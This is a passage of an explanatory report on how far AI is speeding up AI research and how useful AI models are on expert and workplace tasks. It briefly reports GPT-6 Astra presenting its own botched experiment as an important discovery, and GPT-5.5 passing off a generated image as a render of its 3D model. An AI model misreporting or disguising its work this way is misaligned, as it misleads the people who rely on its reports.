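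| Share of research led by AI | How much of the research and development a model directs, under human supervision | 26% (August 2026) | Ratings by the company's own models |
| Speed-up of researchers | How much more a researcher gets done in a day than without AI | About 2.5 times (mid-2026); about 12 times (autumn 2026) | A calculation from the amount of code; informal staff reports |
| Speed-up of capability progress | How much faster the company's models improve than they used to | About 2 times (October 2026) | METR's outside assessment |

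Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half deciding what to try and studying the results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher would be only twice as fast, because the rest of the job would take as long as before. AI would lead none of the research, since a person would still make every decision. The company's models would probably improve at less than twice the old rate, because the researcher would have no additional chips to run experiments on.

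Anthropic published the 26% figure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. The share of work led by Claude had risen quickly, from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic's own models did the rating, and even the people involved in a project can find it hard to say who led it.

Figures from different companies may not measure the same thing. In April 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said well over 30% of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that people had accepted. A programmer who accepts a suggested line is still writing the program, while many of Anthropic's engineers now only describe what they want and review the result. Pichai's figure is also 20 months old, and the share is surely much higher now.

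### What more code is worth

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the eightfold figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. The simplest version of his calculation is

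U = M^β

where U is the speed-up of researchers, M is how many times more code they produce, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. Kwa assumed that β was one half, so U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa settled on a slightly lower estimate of about 2.5. AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing, and people ask it for programs they would not have bothered to write by hand. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with planning or analysis. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

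The estimate was fairly robust, but only because code output happened to have risen about eightfold. Kwa found that at that level, it makes little difference whether extra code can substitute for extra thinking. Anthropic reported in its October filing that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. With 45 in place of 8, the simple formula gives 6.7, but Kwa's fuller model gives a range from about 4, if extra code is of little use without more thinking, to about 12, if it can largely replace thinking. It is also hard to believe that engineers' useful output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Much of the new code may have little value, or the two figures may count code differently.

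Researchers' own estimates of their speed-up aren't very reliable either. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, whose median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speed-up, taken literally, would make the AI as useful to the company as having all its technical staff do four hours of work every hour, including in meetings. The author thought this very unlikely.

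In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the staff survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Question wording can also make a large difference. In METR's own survey of technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

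### From minutes to a working week

METR's time horizons measure what models can do without a researcher's help. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a 50% horizon of about nine minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in February 2025, and GPT-5 reached a little over two hours that August. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take an expert about a working week.

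The doubling time has also shortened. METR's original paper put it at about seven months since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about six months (185 days) for 2024 and four and a half months (135 days) for 2025. The latest figure is about 3.6 months, according to Faisal. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 raises the horizon's yearly growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold.

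The horizons themselves match the latest figure, though only roughly, because METR used a different set of tasks in 2026. The horizon grew from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week, or about 5.6 doublings, in the 21 months between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and METR's update in November 2026. That is one doubling every 3.8 months.

METR is finding such capable models harder to measure, which Kinniment and colleagues mention in the full title of their November update. One reason is cost, since an evaluator would have to pay about $48,000 to time three experts on a single month-long task at $100 an hour each. The alternative is to estimate how long people would need, but the horizon then partly reflects the evaluators' guesses.

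Long tasks in a test also differ from long projects at work. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) said that all its tasks at the time were self-contained and none involved a back-and-forth with a person, while most human projects that last months require people to work together. METR therefore couldn't say whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace an employee on a three-year project. The gap Naam calculated between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work also suggests that horizons overstate how much of a company's own work models can do.

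### Judging what is worth doing

Judgment about research directions is harder to train than skill at checkable tasks, so METR added tasks to its November update that require it.

In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The standard in the first was high, because the judges design evaluations for a living and would presumably reject many ideas from human researchers too. The result is still striking for models that can do a week of programming, because designing evaluations is a routine part of AI research.

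*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a narrower kind of judgment. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, and the study kept 92 pairs for which they largely agreed on the better proposal. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, but the gap between the model and people is too large to be due to chance.

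*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals, written by models with access to the literature up to 2025, with work that scientists published in 2026. The models often predicted the general direction of a field but were much worse at predicting specific approaches. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment, because an original idea that nobody published in 2026 would count against a model even if it was better than the published ones.

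### Choosing experiments

Models do much better when someone gives them a problem and they only have to choose the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). The tested model described an experiment in words, and a separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiment on one advanced chip and reported the result. The model then chose the next experiment, and this repeated until it had used 40 hours of chip time. Because the same agent wrote the code for every model, being better at programming gave a model no advantage.

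The researchers also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

The main measure compares how much chip time a model and a human expert need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took them 40. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average.

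The experts were good but not necessarily the best in the world. With 24 people and eight tasks, the baseline was typically the best of about three attempts. But the comparison favoured people in one way, because Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best human attempt on each task but averaged a model's results over six runs.

Frontier models' efficiency at finding good solutions has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout both periods. Quicker search is valuable to a company whose researchers are waiting for chips, but it may help less with problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick, clear feedback, where one would expect models to do best.

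METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to work with. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

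The trial compares a newer model with an older one, not with no AI. If people are 1.5 times as fast on such a task with Opus 4.6 as without AI, they are 2.7 times as fast with Fable 5. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that many developers now refuse to take part in studies that might require them to work without AI, a problem this design avoids. Everyone also did the same task, so people with the better model couldn't inflate their output by doing easier or less useful work. However, this was a pilot with one task, and a computer could measure success directly. The speed-up would probably be smaller for work whose success is harder to measure, such as designing an evaluation.

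### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of capability progress comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free access to Anthropic's models.

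METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

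According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as they used to. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help, the models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as they used to.

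Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR thought much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so even the full version might not settle the matter.

The public evidence that AI progress is accelerating is much weaker without the data on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That argument no longer works when the unreleased models are included.

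Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's conclusion, even though the company was about to sell shares to the public and might seem to have had a reason to exaggerate. In April 2026 it said that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling of progress. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the August report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

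Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says they may already have crossed that threshold.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

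A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Suppose each has contributed half a unit of progress a year, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate. To double total progress to two units a year, algorithms would have to contribute one and a half units, three times as much as before. If algorithms had originally contributed two thirds of the progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

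Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress = √labour × √experiment compute

With the same computing power for experiments, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes 2² = 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much.

The last step allows for diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. When the pace of progress doubles, they use up the easy improvements twice as fast and need increasing amounts of labour to sustain that pace. Cotra thinks the required increase in labour might be about tenfold after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Her estimate is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

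A tenfold increase in this sense is more useful than hiring ten times as many people, because they would get in one another's way. It is as if each researcher had ten days to think, write and read in every calendar day.

The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour accounted for 70% of algorithmic progress, twofold to threefold gains would require 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. If it accounted for 30%, they would require 10 to 39 times as much, before any allowance for diminishing returns.

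The tenfold figure for labour also depends on the assumption that progress has doubled. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, which is METR's lower figure, then with Cotra's equal shares, algorithms would be improving 1.6 times as fast and labour would need to be about 2.6 times as effective. This is almost exactly Kwa's estimate for the middle of the year. A tenfold increase in labour's effectiveness is therefore a reasonable inference if progress has doubled, but it isn't separate evidence of the doubling.

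### Objections to the twofold estimate

The estimate may rely too much on a single index, which can hide large differences between capabilities. On Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it in software engineering, by 164 to 167, according to Lee. A company could also raise its score faster by training more on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks, without making similar progress elsewhere. Results on the judgment tasks suggest that there is a gap between progress on benchmarks and progress elsewhere.

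METR's time horizons are a rough check on the acceleration. They doubled every 4.5 to 6 months in 2024 and 2025 and now double about every 3.6 months, so they are growing about 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the 1.4 that METR got when it included all developers in the index. Time horizons also measure mainly checkable tasks, so they don't resolve the complaint about judgment, but they make it less likely that the acceleration is a quirk of one index. Twofold is a reasonable estimate for Anthropic's well-specified tasks and probably too high for the industry's released models.

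Another objection is that a shortage of computing power will soon limit progress. Researchers with ten times as many ideas can't test them all if their chips are already in use. Some economists expected this to prevent any large speed-up, so a doubling of the pace of progress would show they were wrong. METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

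A computing bottleneck could still appear later. Choosing experiments better would delay it, because a researcher who needs half as much chip time to reach a result can do as much as one with twice the chips. Kwa estimates that computing power is also growing about threefold a year. However, some improvements to algorithms may only work in very large models, and small experiments wouldn't reveal them, however well chosen.

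Developers' self-reports of how much AI speeds up their work can be unreliable. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. This is a good reason to give little weight to Anthropic's self-reported twelvefold figure. It is a weaker objection to the estimate of doubled progress, which comes mainly from other evidence, including test scores.

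Forecasters familiar with the subject had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. This makes it less likely that the evaluators simply found what they were looking for, though it doesn't show that METR is right.

### Short timelines and feedback loops

Even if the doubling is real, progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. Tom Davidson, who studies this question at the research organisation Forethought, thinks METR's findings strongly support the claim that AI will soon be able to do all AI research (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He thinks they moderately support the further claim that, once AI can do so, progress will get faster and faster even if the supply of computing power stops growing.

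For progress to feed on itself, better models have to provide more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more research in total, and the research has to produce better models. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident about the first link, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have provided a great deal of extra labour. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, since a shortage of computing power could still stop extra labour from helping. He became a little more optimistic about the third, because some recent progress came from improvements that were easier to make than expected.

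The strength of the whole feedback loop matters more than its speed at any one time. Suppose AI does all the research, the last doubling of capability took a year, and the next requires three times as much research effort because the easy improvements are gone. If the better models provide four times as much effort, the next doubling takes nine months, and later ones come faster still if the pattern continues. If they provide only twice as much, it takes 18 months and progress slows. The doubled rate of progress that METR measured is compatible with both cases.

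In his revised version, Davidson adds that the speed-up might come from AI being more useful for coding than he had expected, or from AI being better at AI research in general. If most of the speed-up comes from coding, it will stop growing once AI does nearly all the coding, unless models also get better at choosing research directions, which they still do worse than people.

Forecasts still differ widely. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, much later than Patel's forecast implies. Erdil has argued since 2025 that the need for computing power to run experiments will slow AI's self-improvement, and one year of faster progress is not enough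 to show that he is wrong.

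## Economic usefulness in expert-task tests

Economic usefulness is what a model's work is worth to a buyer, minus the cost of checking and fixing it. If a model prepares a tax return for a few cents, but an accountant takes as long to check it as she would to prepare it herself, the model has saved her nothing.

This would be true even if the return were perfect, so usefulness differs from output quality. It also differs from task automation, in which the model does a whole task and nobody has to fix the result. A rough draft that saves the accountant an hour is useful, even though she still finishes the work herself. Job automation would also have to cover the rest of her job, including finding clients, asking them for missing papers and deciding what to do first. Expert-task tests measure output quality or task automation, so evidence about whole jobs has to come from workplaces and labour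 statistics.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built to cover a large part of the American economy. Its 44 occupations are the mainly computer-based ones with the highest total pay in each of the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP. They include lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges, and together they earn $3 trillion a year.

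Experts in these occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an audio technician draws a stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone, amplifier and monitor goes. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, which take an expert almost seven hours on average, and used them to compare models with people.

Other experts in the same occupation graded a model's work by comparing it with a human expert's, with neither labeled. Each comparison took over an hour. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. It was also partly subjective, and graders agreed only 71% of the time.

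On GDPval in September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders judged as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time. It did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, so part of Claude's lead may have come from how its work looked. Patwardhan and colleagues reported in their 2026 poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that the best model had reached about 74%.

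The 74% includes ties, so the model may have beaten the experts less than three times out of four. The experts won the other 26%, so the model did no better than them only if at least 48% of the comparisons were ties. That would be a lot of ties, so the model probably did better work than a typical expert on these tasks. This still isn't superhuman performance, because the comparison was with one experienced professional, not the best in the field.

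Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing tasks by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake, because many tasks already aren't worth the price of a frontier model. Their test, GDPx, covers 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Their selection is more relevant to power, since someone using AI to get rich doesn't need it to be good at jobs such as concierge work, though GDPval is more relevant to how much ordinary office work AI could do.

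### Why GDPval-AA uses a different scale

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs OpenAI's tasks on new models and calls its version GDPval-AA. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and Claude Fable 5.2 sixth with 1830.

These are Elo ratings, like those in Game Arena, and they come from comparing one model's work with another's. The company fixed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600, so Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 means that a judge should prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. The comparisons don't include any human work, so nobody can convert the ratings into a percentage of wins against experts. Opus 5.5's 36-point lead over Fable 5.2 is small. It means Opus should win about 55% of the time, and each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points.

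Ratings from different versions of the scale aren't comparable either. Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale in September, between rating Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November. Fable 5's rating of 1932 was about 100 points higher, but this doesn't mean the newer model is worse.

OpenAI used human experts as judges, but the first version of GDPval-AA used an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. AI judges are much cheaper, but results from another test suggest that they are better at ranking models than at deciding whether the models' work is good enough.

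### The Remote Labor Index

For that test, the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects already completed by people, mostly freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs and video games. Each comes with a brief, the necessary files, the finished work, and the hours and price the professional reported. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the median was 11.5 hours and $200.

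An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three evaluators then decide by majority vote whether its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the AI work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

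However, many of the failures were hard to dispute. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files, 36% were incomplete, and 46% were of poor quality.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total, so their average value was lower than that of the full set.

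By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Some of the improvement probably came from giving the newer models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best current model may well do better.

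The center also tried using an AI judge, which ranked the models in roughly the right order but accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge could go wrong. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't rendered from it. A judge would notice only by opening the 3D file, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software.

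### Epoch AI's own work

Freelancers usually get a written brief, but employees often have to work out for themselves what a task requires. Epoch AI therefore tests models on jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for employees.

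Epoch judges each model's work against a list of requirements that it would also apply to a human employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but still crammed too much information into a chart. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

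Models that score 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the work alone, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. Meeting every requirement is also a very demanding standard. If a task had 20 requirements and a model had an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 20 only about 36% of the time.

Another reason for caution about the verdict that no model met the standard is that Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will always fail the remaining ones, even as they take over more of the organisation's work. The list of removed tasks would then measure progress better than the score.

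### When delegation pays

Whether an imperfect model is worth using depends on what its failures cost. As an illustration, suppose a job takes an expert seven hours at $60 an hour, for a total of $420. A model attempts the job for $10, and the expert spends an hour and a half reviewing the attempt, which costs another $90. If the attempt is good enough, the job is finished. Otherwise the expert does the whole job herself.

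The expected cost of delegating is

m + r + (1 − p) × h

where m is the cost of the model's attempt, r the cost of reviewing it, p the chance that it succeeds, and h the cost of having the expert do the job. Delegation pays when this is less than h, which means when

p > (m + r) / h = (10 + 90) / 420 ≈ 24%

The buyer could also keep asking the model for new attempts until one succeeds, which costs (m + r) / p on average.

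| Success rate | One attempt, then the expert | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $478 | $1,000 |
| 24% | $419 | $417 |
| 50% | $310 | $200 |
| 75% | $205 | $133 |

The break-even point is the same for both methods, but repeating greatly increases both the savings from a good model and the added cost of a bad one. The last column assumes that attempts are independent. As with OpenAI's mathematics problems, they probably aren't, so repeating would save less than the column shows.

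Patwardhan and colleagues did the same calculation with costs from GDPval. An expert's work cost $361 on average and a review cost $86, which also puts the break-even point at about 24%. GPT-4o, which beat the expert only 12.5% of the time, would have increased costs. GPT-5, at 39%, would have cut them by about 15%, a modest saving given that the model's attempts alone were 474 times cheaper than the expert's work.

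The calculation leaves out mistakes that the reviewer misses. If one extra $10,000 mistake got through in every 100 jobs, the average cost of delegating a job would rise by $100. The break-even point in the example would then double to about 48%. Buyers of legal or medical work therefore need far more reliable models than buyers of social media posts.

It also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless. If the expert could repair it in half the time the job would take from scratch, each failure would cost $210 to fix. Delegating would then cost $310 even if every attempt failed, compared with $420 for the expert to do the whole job. A model that never meets Epoch's standard could therefore save Epoch money if its drafts are easy to fix.

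Reviewing each project on the Remote Labor Index took only about 11 minutes, but running the model could be expensive. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it spent the full budget, it would need to succeed on about 24% of average-priced projects to break even, and on more than 75% of those priced at $200. Its actual success rate of 15.8% would be too low, although it presumably spent less than that on many projects.

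A low average score is still compatible with a lot of profitable use, because buyers can choose which projects to give to agents. In 2025, agents did best on the index at audio and image work, report writing and interactive charts. If all of Fable 5's successes came from one fifth of the projects, and a buyer could identify those projects in advance, Fable 5 would succeed on 79% of them, and the buyer could give the other projects to people.

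### Why the tests give such different verdicts

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, two tests released about a month apart. Task length explains some of the difference. Projects in the index take people about four times as long on average as GDPval's public tasks, and models did worse on GDPval as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety reports that models don't do worse on longer projects within the index. They fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and can finish some coding tasks that would take a person hours.

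The kind of file a client wants probably matters more. Many of the index's projects require video, sound or 3D models, and agents have trouble inspecting these for mistakes. GDPval has more documents, spreadsheets and slides, but formatting caused problems there too. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until the researchers told it to check its pages as images. After that, graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The index also leaves out some work that models do well, such as back-end programming, because evaluators can't easily judge it in a web browser. It may therefore understate how much remote work AI can do.

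Missing context helps explain Epoch's verdict. GDPval's prompts include everything a model needs to know. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. The models Epoch tested had to gather much of the context themselves. Missing context can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, though, because its briefs contain enough information to complete the projects.

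The tests also differ in what counts as success. GDPval measures which work an expert prefers, but a buyer may be happy with work that comes second. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its work in them as bad or catastrophic. If the rest was usable, a buyer could have used about 82% of everything GPT-5 produced, more than twice its official score. On the Remote Labor Index, work has to be acceptable to a client and satisfy the brief as well as the professional's did. Epoch's standard is stricter still, because a person has to step in if even one requirement is unmet. GDPval-AA doesn't test whether work is acceptable, since a judge can prefer the better of two files that no client would pay for.

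## Economic usefulness in workplaces and national statistics

Expert-task tests leave out some of the time and effort of using AI at work, where someone has to explain the job to the AI, wait for it, correct its mistakes and get colleagues to approve the result. Field studies account for this because researchers measure how much real work gets done or how long it takes from start to finish.

Gains for individual workers can also fail to reach the whole economy. A programmer may finish in half the time, but customers don't benefit if the work then waits a week for approval. A company that produces more may only be taking customers from a rival, which leaves the economy no bigger. Studies of workers, firms and countries can therefore reach different results and all be correct.

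### Individual workers

METR ran the best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

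The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

These programmers were unusually hard to help because they knew their projects very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the standards for accepting changes were high. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old.

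METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR 2026).

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning from the first (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new recruits (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

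Both intervals for the second trial include zero, and METR thinks the results probably understate how much AI helped. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to give up AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours without AI and two with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing.

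This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer submits only the rest, the trial will find that AI saves no time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence of this pattern in METR's data. AI sped up the tasks in the trial by 6% overall, but by 12% where programmers had expected it to help a lot.

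Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long any one task had taken. METR now believes AI was probably speeding up experienced programmers by early 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the speed-up as material. METR bases this judgment partly on interviews, and the trial can't show how large the speed-up is.

Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can also be unreliable. In its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR looked closely at seven who said AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

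In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 new customer-service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The company randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Those workers identified problems 8.2% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter, a saving of about six seconds. Their customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

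In an experiment Alibaba ran in early 2024, an AI assistant seems to have made the best workers worse. Customers rated them lower and returned more often, perhaps because the assistant's suggestions distracted people who were already handling several chats at once. Testing the assistant's diagnoses alone would not have revealed this. But the experiment is weak evidence about what current models could do, because it predates them and workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats.

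### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

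The company had nearly reached its target after ten months. The announcement itself made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. When He and colleagues controlled strictly for changes over time that affected everyone, they found a gain of about 1.5-fold instead of twofold. The company was also an ideal customer for AI and didn't limit how much its engineers could use. The gain was mostly in newer code, with very little in old code. This may help explain METR's first result, which came from programmers working on large, mature projects.

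The extra output meant that each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company had to undo or fix didn't rise, but problems caused by code that nobody understands well could take years to appear.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026), a larger study, also found higher output with AI. For the same amount of coding time, 16,223 Microsoft engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks they used the company's coding assistant most than in the weeks they didn't use it. This wasn't an experiment either, and engineers may use AI most when their work suits it.

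### Is that automation?

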